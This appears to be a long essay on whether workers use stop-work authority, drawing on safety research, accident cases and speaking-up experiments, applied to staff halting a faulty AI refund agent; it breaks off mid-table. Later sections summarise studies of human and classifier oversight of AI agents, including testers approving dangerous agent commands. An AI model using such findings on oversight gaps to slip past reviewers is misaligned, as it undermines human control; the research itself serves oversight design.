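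Unions could make workers more willing to stop work by giving them someone to defend them. *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (National Academies, 2018) summarises a workshop at which Rick Engler of the US Chemical Safety Board said that the Gulf of Mexico had essentially no offshore unions, whereas about 90 of 140 US refineries had union representation. Engler argued that people need some way of acting together to feel confident speaking out, but he described the data linking safety committees to better safety as very limited. Other participants replied that elected safety representatives can serve the same purpose without a union.

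Steve Rae told the workshop that some people in the British offshore industry still worried that becoming a safety representative would damage their careers. In Norway, people who held a union or safety post gave worse ratings than others on four of Havtil's six measures, including management's commitment to safety, but not on freedom to speak. They may see more problems because of their posts, or people who already see problems may be more likely to seek such posts. Neither result shows how ordinary union members differ from non-members.

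### Why few proven cases do not show that fear is unfounded

Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers from punishing workers for exercising their rights under the Act. Workers who are punished this way have 30 days to complain to OSHA. A complaint must meet several requirements before it counts as proven, so a low number of successful complaints does not necessarily show that workers have little to fear.

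The worker must first recognise the penalty, know about the law and file in time. This may be easy after a sudden dismissal, but it is harder if a supervisor gradually assigns worse shifts, because the worker may not see a pattern until the deadline for challenging the first change has passed. Someone who waits for an internal appeal may also miss the deadline. Other cases end in a settlement, with no finding about whether the employer broke the law.

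Suppose that 1,000 workers are penalized for reporting a danger. If 100 of them file complaints in time, 25 of those complaints settle, and investigators can prove 3 of the rest, the record will contain 3 proven cases. These figures are illustrative, but they show how retaliation can be widespread even when few cases are proven.

A comment under Ragain and colleagues' article illustrates how hard retaliation can be to prove. A reader with a history of excellent reviews reported an unsafe condition, which managers judged acceptable. An OSHA inspector later noticed the same problem, the company had to correct it, and the managers were reprimanded. According to the reader, they then made life miserable for the staff. Later, after an executive complained about the reader's safety suggestions, the company held an early performance review, found the reader unsuitable and dismissed them. Nobody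 has verified this account. If it is accurate, the company had a written reason for the dismissal that did not mention safety, while the managers' earlier hostility might have left no record.

The law also doesn't cover much of what deters people. The American right to refuse applies only to a worker's own dangerous task, so a call handler dismissed for halting the refund agent would probably have no claim under section 11(c), and the case would never appear among the successful claims. OSHA also can't do anything about a colleague's anger, the reason the RAD Group's respondents gave most often for staying silent.

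Fear of retaliation can reduce the number of recorded cases. If everyone in a contact centre is too frightened to stop the agent, managers have nobody to punish, and the centre records as few cases as one where managers thank people for stopping it. A meaningful rate of retaliation would divide the number of penalties by the number of people who stopped work or objected. Complaint statistics include only some of the penalties and don't record how many people stopped work or objected.

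Workers can also reasonably fear retaliation that is unlikely. If one stop in a hundred leads to a dismissal that costs the worker £20,000, a worker loses an average of £200 per stop. A handler who gains only the satisfaction of preventing some wrong refunds might sensibly choose not to stop the agent. In a workplace with 100 stops a year, there would also be one such dismissal a year on average, and colleagues would hear about it.

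None of this proves that retaliation is common, since rumours can also make people fear it. An employer could check by tracking people for a year after they stop an agent and comparing their shifts, pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues.

### What safety climate scores can predict

Safety climate is workers' shared view of how far their organisation really puts safety before output. The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50) measures it with 50 statements that workers rate on a four-point scale. Researchers average the ratings under each of seven headings, including management's justice in safety matters, which relates to fear of blame, and workers' trust that safety systems are effective, which relates to futility. A workplace could score well on one of these and badly on the other, so a single overall score may hide the reason people don't stop work.

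Researchers disagree about how well these scores predict safety outcomes. James's (2023) master's thesis, *To explore and critically analyse the relationship between a worksite's perceived safety*, cites Zohar (2010) and Huang and colleagues (2017), who describe safety climate as a robust predictor of safety behaviour and outcomes across many industries. But *Human Factors* (2020), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, warns that survey scores do not reliably predict safety outcomes, particularly major accidents. It also notes that the research is correlational, so a good climate may not itself make a workplace safer.

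Both views could be right, because an average effect across many workplaces may not help much in predicting what happens at any one of them. Suppose a good safety climate halves a site's annual chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, about 18% of sites with a poor climate would have such an accident, compared with 10% of those with a good one. That would be a large and valuable effect, but most sites in both groups would have no major accident, and a manager could not tell from climate scores which sites would have one.

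James's own results show that comparing a few sites can mislead. The thesis surveyed three offshore worksites in the UK, involving eight organisations. The site with the worst safety performance, where an injury had recently caused lost working time, scored highest on all seven NOSACQ-50 headings and on an eighth that James had added about accidents and near misses. James suggests that the site's leaders had responded well, by looking for causes rather than someone to blame. With only three sites, the result could also reflect other differences between them.

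Havtil's *RNNP*, a page about its 2017 survey in Norway, reports that workers' ratings of safety culture fell while serious injuries rose, but that indicators of major-accident risk had improved. Workers' ratings may track everyday injuries better than rare disasters, though one such year is little evidence either way. An employer should be similarly cautious about treating good safety-climate scores as evidence that staff would stop a faulty agent.

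### Stated willingness and actual conduct

People's accounts of how they would behave can be much more favourable than their colleagues' experience of them. The RAD Group's respondents overwhelmingly said they would welcome someone intervening in their own unsafe behaviour, yet they also reported that other people frequently became angry and defensive when they intervened. Some of that may be due to tactless interventions, as the authors suggest. Some respondents may also be less welcoming on a busy rig than they say they would be in a questionnaire.

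Even the 39% intervention rate is based on what respondents remember. It leaves out unsafe acts they failed to notice, and people may remember the times they spoke up better than the times they let something pass. Respondents reported intervening in 62% of the unsafe acts they also recorded under their company's observation scheme. Recording an act may encourage people to intervene, or they may be more likely to record acts in which they have already intervened. An intervention could be as little as a quick word with a colleague, so the 39% is not comparable with the 3% of unstable approaches in which pilots go around.

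People who feel safe speaking up may still stay silent. Most of the pilots who continued an unstable approach, for example, expected their company to support a go-around. Workplace Insight's *Three-quarters of people say they feel psychologically safe at work* reports that 77% of frontline employees in the UK felt safe speaking up about problems or improvements, while 63% of senior managers thought their workers felt this way. Forrester Consulting carried out the study for SafetyCulture, which sells workplace software. The result suggests that managers may overestimate fear, but it doesn't show how often those 77% speak up when they see a problem.

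### What an AI poll asked

More than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security, privacy and related fields answered a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% said within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* reports the results, which ISACA released in March 2026.

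The article's headline makes the poll's finding sound more alarming than it is, as the magazine's account did with the RAD Group's survey. A person who doesn't know how long a halt would take may still work for an organisation that can halt the system in seconds, and an auditor may have no reason to know.

The results are still worrying. Respondents who gave a time were estimating it, and may have left out the minutes needed to find someone with the right password. Even an hour can be too long, since an agent that issues a wrong refund every five seconds would issue 720 in that time.

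Respondents also disagreed about who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. One in five didn't know, while 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security. This uncertainty could make reporting seem more futile, because a call handler who reports a faulty agent may never get a reply if the organisation hasn't decided who is responsible for it.

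The poll also asked how people oversee AI decisions. Some 36% said that humans approve most of the AI's actions in advance, 26% that humans review selected decisions afterwards and 11% that they step in only when something alerts them. Another 20% didn't know. Where people review decisions afterwards or wait for an alert, the first wrong refund will usually have gone out before anyone can object, so stopping the AI quickly matters more.

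ISACA polled specialists and did not ask whether frontline staff could stop an agent or would dare to. An employer could find out by asking handlers about the last time they saw the agent make a mistake, rather than whether they would stop it in theory. It could ask whether they had a stop button, whether they used it and what they expected to happen if they did. Comparing the answers with the agent's log would show how accurately handlers remember what they did.

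## Field studies and accident investigations

Researchers who spend a shift beside workers can see whether they stop work, without relying on what people remember or are willing to admit, but few researchers have done this. Two studies with an author in common show how much the method matters. Gas workers questioned for one study said that stopping was often hard, while researchers who followed water crews through their working days for the other saw them stop very often.

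### What gas workers said about stopping

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They wanted to know what helps people use stop-work authority and what gets in the way.

They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, other people and the technical circumstances of the job as well as on individual willingness, so a written authority to stop achieves little unless the workplace supports it.

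*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) summarises the focus groups' findings in more detail. One reason to stop was a breach of procedure in a worker's own task or a colleague's. The obstacles included fear of others' reactions, disagreement about how risky the task was, and doubt about whether the worker would seem credible. Experience and job security also affected whether people spoke up.

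Workers found it easier to stop when managers and the team backed them, and when they could give a specific procedure or a stop-work policy as their reason. Someone who can cite a rule doesn't have to win an argument about the risk, which probably helps most when the other person is more senior.

Stopping could also take several forms. The usual one at the water utility was to transfer the unsafe work to somebody else.

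Some obstacles were administrative. David Provan, who co-wrote the gas study, interviews Jop Havinga in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. Provan recalls that having to explain a stop to a supervisor, ring a call centre or go through some other process was one more barrier. The study's title, apparently a participant's remark, suggests another obstacle, which is that the job is still there after the worker has stopped.

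The focus groups identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is. Provan acknowledges that the researchers never watched anyone decide to stop. Participants also spoke in front of other workers, which may have made some reluctant to admit fear. When asked about stopping for safety, people are likely to remember a confrontation better than a quiet change of plan.

### How water crews stopped

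Havinga spent three months at a water utility studying how its safety rules affected frontline work. Stopping was not the original subject. Havinga overheard two fairly new operators discussing which jobs they should hand over, and realised that crews had been doing this throughout the fieldwork.

The findings come mainly from shifts with six crews, totaling ten operators, who repaired leaks and burst pipes. Some crews were one operator with a truck and others were two people with an excavator, and a dispatch office assigned their jobs. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew decided, or considered, not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual people.

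By this measure, stops were routine, with at least one on more than half of the days observed. Single operators handed over all or part of almost half of the observed jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Two-person crews also handed over some jobs without starting them, but they never handed over a job they had started.

Crews handed over a job when another team had better tools or more people, or when the repair would outlast the shift. They also handed over jobs when a repair would cut off many customers around dinner time, or when a site lay inside a rail corridor and nobody had arranged for a railway observer. In conversation, operators also cited fatigue and the risk of waking residents at night.

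Acting on several of these reasons makes work safer, since a tired operator with the wrong tool is more likely to get hurt. But the operators were choosing the best way to mend the pipe, and they did not describe their decisions as safety decisions. Newcomers treated knowing when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

Safety checklists rarely caused a stop. Before certain hazardous activities, an operator had to confirm on a tablet that each precaution was in place. All but one crew said a checklist they had filled in that day contained at least one impossible item. Some crews ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some marked it with a cross. Crews disagreed about what counted as "machinery" or an "authorised person", but they did the work in much the same way.

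Handing the job to another crew would not have helped in these cases, because that crew would have had the same tools and checklist. Vehicle inspections had a similar problem. One operator said a two-person crew would need two hours to do them all thoroughly. The inspections included checking the trailer and excavator for dirt, but the depots had nowhere to wash them.

Havinga saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once. An operator arrived at a job, realised it was inside a rail corridor, and told the dispatch office and a supervisor that the job needed a railway observer. The operator had not opened the checklist, although the requirement was on it. This rule differed from the impossible ones because following it changed the conditions. Once somebody had arranged an observer, the next crew could work more safely.

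### What made handing over easy or hard

Crews could usually stop easily because another crew could take the job and nobody asked them to justify the decision. They told the dispatch office what the job needed, and the office accepted their assessment. Nobody expected a crew to finish every job it received. Sometimes the crew and the office expected a handover before the crew arrived, because the member of the public who reported the fault had described it too vaguely.

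Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. One dismissed the company's "zero harm" slogan as a motto, but said stopping when you don't feel safe "is actually how we do things".

Operators found it harder to stop when customers had no water. A small leak that only made the grass wet could wait, but they took pride in serving the public and felt pressure to restore a supply. They were also reluctant to stop with a hole open, because they would have had to fill it in for another crew to dig out again or leave it as a hazard for passers-by. If a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available, they carried on.

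Crews at the most remote depot worried most about the extra work a handover created for colleagues. They were also the most likely to hear what happened to the jobs they gave up. Telling people the results of their stops may therefore discourage them if they mainly hear about the burden on others.

The researchers did not count the jobs that crews should have stopped, so the number of handovers cannot be converted into a usage rate. A crew that readily hands over awkward repairs might still continue with a dangerous one. Local supervisors also arranged which teams Havinga visited, and crews may have behaved differently with a researcher in the passenger seat.

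### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Gas workers | Water crews |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Ten focus groups | Three months of observation and interviews |
| What counted as a stop | Halting a task judged unsafe | Not finishing a job as assigned, for any reason |
| How people saw it | Often difficult | Usually an ordinary part of the job |
| Role of rules | Gave people a reason to cite | Prompted thought but rarely a stop |
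| What helped | Support from managers and the team | Another crew, and no need to justify the decision |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. If the water utility had counted only tasks that crews halted for safety, it might have recorded little besides the rail-corridor job. Under the wider definition, nearly half of the single operators' jobs involved a stop. A researcher who asked these operators when they had last stopped work for safety would probably have missed most of their handovers.

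Havinga makes a similar point in the podcast and expects every organisation to have both easy and very difficult stops, in different proportions. Provan's example of a difficult stop is a pilot deciding not to take off in bad weather with 300 passengers on board. The pilot can't solve the problem by handing the flight to another crew, because they would face the same weather.

Weber and colleagues found that explicit authority to stop helps people, but Havinga and colleagues doubt that policies or assertiveness training are the best support and would rather give crews another way to complete the job. Both could be right, because a policy is useful to someone who has to defend a stop, and the water crews seldom had to. Havinga and colleagues suspect that the utility's division of labour helped, because dispatchers, supervisors and crews all took part in planning. Where a single supervisor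 assigns the work, handing it back is more likely to feel like defying that person.

The two groups also seem to have found stopping hard for similar reasons. When the water crews had no replacement, stopping meant that nothing would get done, and they became as reluctant as the gas study's title suggests. This suggests that willingness to stop depends on the circumstances of the job rather than on a difference in courage between gas and water workers. However, this compares only two workplaces, and no study followed the same people from one to the other.

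A contact centre could resemble either workplace. If pausing the refund agent sends its cases to a team that can process them by hand, the call handler is choosing how the refunds get paid. If the cases pile up instead, the handler is leaving the refunds unpaid.

### Flight decks and a car plant

Some organisations give people with very little other power the authority to stop work. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking personnel may suspend operations. According to Havinga and colleagues, this authority was part of how the ships organised safety, and it became central to research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents.

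Distributed stop authority can exist within a strict chain of command. In a navy, a junior sailor who takes orders on almost everything else can still have the right to halt the aircraft. But we cannot infer from this right how often sailors use it or how many hazards they let pass.

Havinga and colleagues saw that the water crews were looking for a way to succeed when they stopped work, whereas research on high-reliability organisations tends to explain such stops by a constant concern with what might fail. The difference may matter for an AI agent in an office, because call handlers spend their day trying to help customers and are unlikely to think of themselves as safety staff.

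A car plant in Fremont, California, comes closer to testing whether people who have never been allowed to stop work can learn to do it. General Motors closed the plant in 1982, when it was among the company's worst for productivity, quality and labour relations. It reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota ran daily operations. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that 99% of the production workers employed at the start had worked at the old plant. The building had changed little apart from a new stamping plant.

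General Motors traditionally did not let workers stop the line. Toyota's managers argued about whether to install the andon cord. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled, "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest." The managers installed it and allowed 60 seconds to solve a problem before the line stopped.

NUMMI soon reached world-class productivity and quality, so the cord evidently did not keep the plant from performing well. Its workers had much the same backgrounds as the plant's earlier workforce, which counts against the idea that American car workers were unsuited to the system. Adler and colleagues say that workers had to judge whether a problem was serious enough to risk stopping the line, which makes pulling the cord sound like a weightier decision than calling for help.

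NUMMI changed a great deal besides the cord, however:

- New production workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months. A typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 hours in the first year.
- Workers belonged to teams of four to six and helped to design their own tasks.
- The union contract committed the company to cutting managers' pay and bringing outsourced work back into the plant before it laid anyone off. Many workers doubted this promise at first.

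Any of these changes could have made people more willing to pull the cord. The workers had also seen their plant close once, which gave them a strong reason to make the new one succeed. Good results at the plant therefore can't show how much the cord contributed, or how often workers held back from using it.

The managers' worry about idle workers applies less to AI agents. Everyone on an assembly line gets a rest when it stops, whereas stopping a refund agent may add its unfinished cases to the call handlers' work. An employer should probably worry more that staff will leave the agent running to avoid the backlog than that they will stop it to rest.

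### When authority exists only on paper

Clear authority to stop a process does not always prevent an accident. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2018) describes a high-risk facility whose written procedures let operators start an emergency shutdown without approval. This authority was explicit in the training materials, and operators confirmed in interviews that they had been trained and understood the procedures. An explosion still injured people and damaged property.

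CCPS presents the case as management's failure to support stop-work authority, and adds that investigations undermined the shutdown process. An investigation can discourage stops even if it blames no one, because operators have to spend hours explaining themselves. In the earlier decision rule, an inquiry after every stop would raise c, the trouble of stopping, even for people who were right to stop. If c rose from 1 to 5, a worker who faced no penalty for a false stop would wait until a fault was 50% likely, rather than 10%, before stopping.

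The water utility, by contrast, accepted a crew's assessment without argument. An employer still needs to find out what went wrong with a refund agent, but it can usually start with the agent's log and let the person who stopped the agent move on to the next call.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how dangerous it can be not to stop work. In April 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil and gas) at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig and killed eleven people. The federal rule that gives everyone on an offshore facility the authority to stop work dates from 2013, so any such authority on the rig had another source.

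Michael Fry was a superintendent for the drilling company Transocean at the time of the accident, and six of the dead were his friends. The National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018) reports his remarks at a workshop on offshore safety. Fry recalled a separate incident on his first day offshore, when a supervisor asked why he had done nothing. He answered that everybody else had been standing around, so what they were doing had seemed normal.

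That explanation did not involve fear, so a promise of no reprisals would not have addressed the cause. Fry's remedy was half an hour of training on each day of a three-week stint offshore, with a "what if" question for the trainees to answer the next day.

Fry also complained that workers now lack confidence, so they tend to stop and call the office when they see a problem. If that is right, some stops happen because people don't know their equipment well enough to fix a fault themselves. A poorly trained crew would then stop more often, and a manager might mistake this for a healthy willingness to speak up.

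David Walker of Halliburton, an oilfield services company, attributed much of the difficulty to middle managers, who have to balance safety against other business goals. Workers say they stay silent because speaking up will take time and cost money. Walker wanted managers to practise thanking anyone who stops a job, even if the person is wrong, and warned that one misplaced comment could destroy trust that takes months or years to rebuild. Walker had worked with four organisations that celebrate stops even when they cost millions of dollars.

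Stan Kaczmarek, who ran the offshore regulator's safety-management section, was more cautious. He wrote that companies had largely taken steps to involve their workers, as the rules required. But audits sometimes found unsigned job safety analyses, or employees who were not trained for their assigned task. Kaczmarek thought a company's culture probably affects its workers more than the text of the regulations does.

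These speakers drew on long experience of the industry, but they were giving opinions and had not investigated what the Deepwater Horizon's crew knew or feared. Their remarks are better evidence of the pressures offshore workers generally face than of why work continued on that rig.

### The escalator at Davis station

A camera recorded the death of Steven McCluskey at Davis station, near Boston, so it is easier to reconstruct. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. Perez, relying on the *Boston Globe*, puts the first call at about 20 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

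The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority's advice to press the stop button and then call the emergency number. Pressing the button took no technical knowledge, and there was no supervisor who might be annoyed.

According to Perez's account, most riders used the staircase alongside, but two pulled briefly at McCluskey before moving on. The study of street conflicts discussed earlier counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. The riders' attempt at Davis station would count under that broad standard, although the escalator kept moving.

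People may think to help someone in trouble with a machine without thinking to stop the machine. They naturally look at the person, while the stop button is on the machine. A call handler might likewise spend ten minutes correcting one customer's double refund without thinking to stop the agent that caused it.

The passer-by's call for help was useful, and the employee arrived within minutes, but pressing the button would have stopped the steps at once. Reporting a faulty agent is also slower than stopping it, though reporting may come more naturally to people who are used to passing problems to someone in charge.

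Passers-by may also have misread the scene, though the video does not show what they were thinking. Just before five in the morning, someone hurrying for a train might think a man lying at the foot of an escalator was drunk or asleep. The bystander effect is a less obvious explanation than it seems, because 12 people passed in 18 minutes, an average of one every 90 seconds. If they were spread out, many would have had few others nearby to rely on.

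In a second accident on the same escalator, on 31 July 2026, a woman fell and her clothing caught in the machinery, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the stop button. She suffered a hand injury.

The publicity or the safety campaign may have influenced this rider, who was also on the same escalator, just ahead of someone who had fallen, and so was well placed to see that the machine was the danger. Many of those who passed McCluskey were on the stairs. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) now tells passengers to look for the emergency stops as they approach, so that they think of the button before they need it.

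### The limits of hindsight

Anyone who watches the Davis station video now knows that McCluskey was choking, but each passer-by saw only a few seconds of the scene. Similarly, a call handler may see only one odd entry in a log where a manager later sees hundreds.

Investigators can reduce this bias by showing reviewers only what the worker could see at the time and mixing the case in with similar ones that turned out to be harmless. If most reviewers would also have let the agent run, the screen or the training is more likely than the worker's attitude to have caused the missed stop.

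Accidents are also a biased sample. Suppose escalators trap people's clothing 200 times a year and somebody promptly presses the button in 190 cases. The other 10 are likely to produce most of the serious injuries, and therefore most of the news reports and investigations. A reader of those reports could conclude that people almost never press the button promptly, when they do so 95% of the time. The July accident drew more attention than a hand injury normally would because a man had died on the same escalator.

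Studying only places with an impressive record can also mislead. Aircraft carriers and NUMMI attracted researchers partly because they performed well, and other organisations may have given people the same authority with worse results. To learn which features matter, researchers would need to compare the carriers and NUMMI with similar ships and plants that did badly.

Either the escalator case or the CCPS plant case is enough to disprove the idea that people with clear permission to stop something will always do so. Neither can show how often such arrangements fail or which change would have prevented the harm. An employer could begin to answer those questions for its own agent by investigating the occasions when staff stopped it in time as carefully as those when they did not.

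## Experiments on speaking up and catching machine errors

Accident investigators can suggest why people failed to stop a machine, but they can't test the explanation because nobody can rerun the accident with one thing changed. Researchers can come closer to testing one with an experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different conditions, such as training or no training, and compare what they do. Most experiments on speaking up come from hospitals and aviation, while those on machine errors increasingly use AI agents.

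### Training people to challenge a superior

In more than 80% of the major airline accidents that US investigators examined, the first officer had failed to monitor and challenge the captain (van Ginkel, de Jong and colleagues, *Assertiveness and Responsiveness in Teams; Essential for Mission Command*, 2014). Airlines therefore began to train junior crew to be more assertive. After a 2009 crash at Lubbock, Texas, the US accident board also asked for exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns and captains learn to support them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

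An older experiment supports the emphasis on practice. Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996), in *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, gave 60 college students assertiveness training that aimed either to change their attitudes or to teach them the skill. Both kinds improved students' attitudes to assertiveness in a team, but behaviour changed only with practice and feedback. The behaviours studied included pointing out a possible problem, maintaining an opinion and offering a solution. An employer that judges a course by an attitude questionnaire could therefore think it had worked when nobody was speaking up more than before.

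Results from the cockpit are less encouraging. Havinga and colleagues cite Jentsch and Smith-Jentsch (2001) for evidence that some aviation programmes made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. But researchers have not found that crew training as a whole, which also covers other skills, improves safety. Serious accidents are so rare that a real benefit could be hard to detect. The listener may matter as much as the speaker. Van Ginkel and colleagues studied 67 naval helicopter crews in a simulator and found that when the pilot had a higher rank, observers were rated as less assertive and pilots as less responsive. The crew members rated each other in a questionnaire, and ranks were not randomly assigned.

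*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a harder test with experienced doctors. Between 2008 and 2011, 71 anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions took part in a simulated operation during a mandatory course. Thirty-five of them, chosen at random, attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, which included role-play, before the simulation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards. The simulation gave each doctor a reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. Raemer and colleagues analysed the videos and found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations.

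*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that only a quarter of the participants challenged the fellow anaesthesiologist. From that baseline, a trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting a change only if the workshop had raised the share to nearly 60%. The workshop may have had a smaller benefit, but the trial gives no reason to expect a large one from a single workshop.

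An earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues did find that doctors spoke up more after similar training. The researchers had told participants they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected this to raise scores a lot. Doctors who expect a test of speaking up will look for something to object to, but at work they rarely have such warning of a problem.

### Changes in conduct and changes in attitude

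O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts in healthcare to improve speaking up or a team's sense that speaking up is safe. The results depend partly on what the researchers measured.

| What staff received | Observed conduct | Attitudes and self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Interns: videos of senior doctors describing times when they had found it hard to speak up | No significant improvement in exercises with simulated patients | Mixed results |
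| Newborn-resuscitation teams: teamwork training | More questions, information sharing and assertion in a simulated emergency | Not the main measure |
| Nurses: videos of senior staff supporting speaking up, then a discussion and action plans | None | Better survey scores and self-reported behaviour; no change in the control group |
| Emergency department: role-play, debriefings and staff meetings | None | Better teamwork scores, with no separate result for speaking up |

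The resuscitation study, a randomised trial, is the clearest example of training that changed behaviour. Participants learned a set of team behaviours for one kind of emergency and were tested in the same kind. Participants in Raemer's workshop had to apply what they learned to three different situations.

Incident counts are as ambiguous here as counts of stops. Counts of near misses and serious events that needed investigation fell after one course, while reports of unprofessional behaviour rose for three years after another. Either change could be due to how much people report or how safely they work.

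None of the 14 studies tested a rule that protects people who stop work. The nurses' videos came closest, because they aimed to remove any impression that speaking up would bring a penalty, but they were only a statement of support. The emergency department's training took place under a hospital policy that held staff accountable for speaking up, which is a duty rather than a protection, and the study did not isolate the policy's effect. These experiments therefore provide no direct support for the main promise that companies make to people with stop authority, that nobody will punish them for using it.

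Research since that review has not settled the matter. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, a recent analysis of hospital staff's accounts, observes that it is still hard to get people to speak up despite sustained efforts.

### How much the boss's behaviour matters

A single remark by the person in charge can have a much larger effect on whether people speak up than a workshop. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half of the students that their opinion was important, and told the others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later, the surgeon told every student to cut without burning.

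Of the students the surgeon had encouraged, 82% questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 30% of those the surgeon had discouraged. The experiment is unusually close to a test of stop authority because students had to refrain from cutting as well as voice a doubt. But no group had a surgeon who said nothing either way, so perhaps most students would have objected anyway and the harsh remark silenced them. In that case, an employer would gain more by restraining hostile supervisors than by coaching friendly ones.

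Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, did not find the same effect. They put 34 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated airway emergency with a senior colleague who followed either a strict or an inclusive script and made clearly wrong decisions. The trainees' willingness to challenge those decisions did not differ significantly between the scripts.

The trial was small, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The surgeon's remark also directly addressed whether questions were welcome, whereas the script changed the anaesthetist's general manner. If that explains the results, a supervisor in the contact centre should tell call handlers explicitly that they may stop the refund agent, because being pleasant may not be enough.

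### Following a machine's wrong advice

A worker deciding whether to stop an AI agent usually has no superior to contradict, but may defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a handler approves a second refund because the agent recommends it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the agent has already paid a refund twice but reports that everything is fine.

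Experiments have mostly tested errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and the rates can be modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI system's answer. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so they abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. Much of the AI's advice was correct, so the rate was higher among assessments with wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often these errors occurred but appeared to make them larger.

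People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both the American public and cadets at the US military academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. 9.0% of the public's responses followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of the cadets'. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. Their training may have helped them resist incorrect advice, but they differ from the public in many other ways.

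Expertise and a personal stake in the answer seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing their own kind of work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

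The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The report adds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but this does not show that threatening to blame people would help them spot errors.

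One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. A call handler could do this with a refund that still awaits approval. If the AI agent has already paid the customer, though, the handler has to notice a problem without being asked to check for one.

### Errors that look like success

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a current coding agent. Each of 36 people used the agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect that passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

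Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking people how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the bad code. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, compared with 10.8 minutes where they caught it. Some who missed it had run tests that could not have revealed it, and others had misread evidence of it.

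A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible one, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. Over the whole experiment, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

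Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed, though their confidence hardly changed. The improvement fits the older finding that people need feedback to change their behavior, but everyone received the feedback, so ordinary practice could explain it.

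### One dangerous command among many prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on people overseeing an agent, and it comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

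The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides what to block. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

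Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
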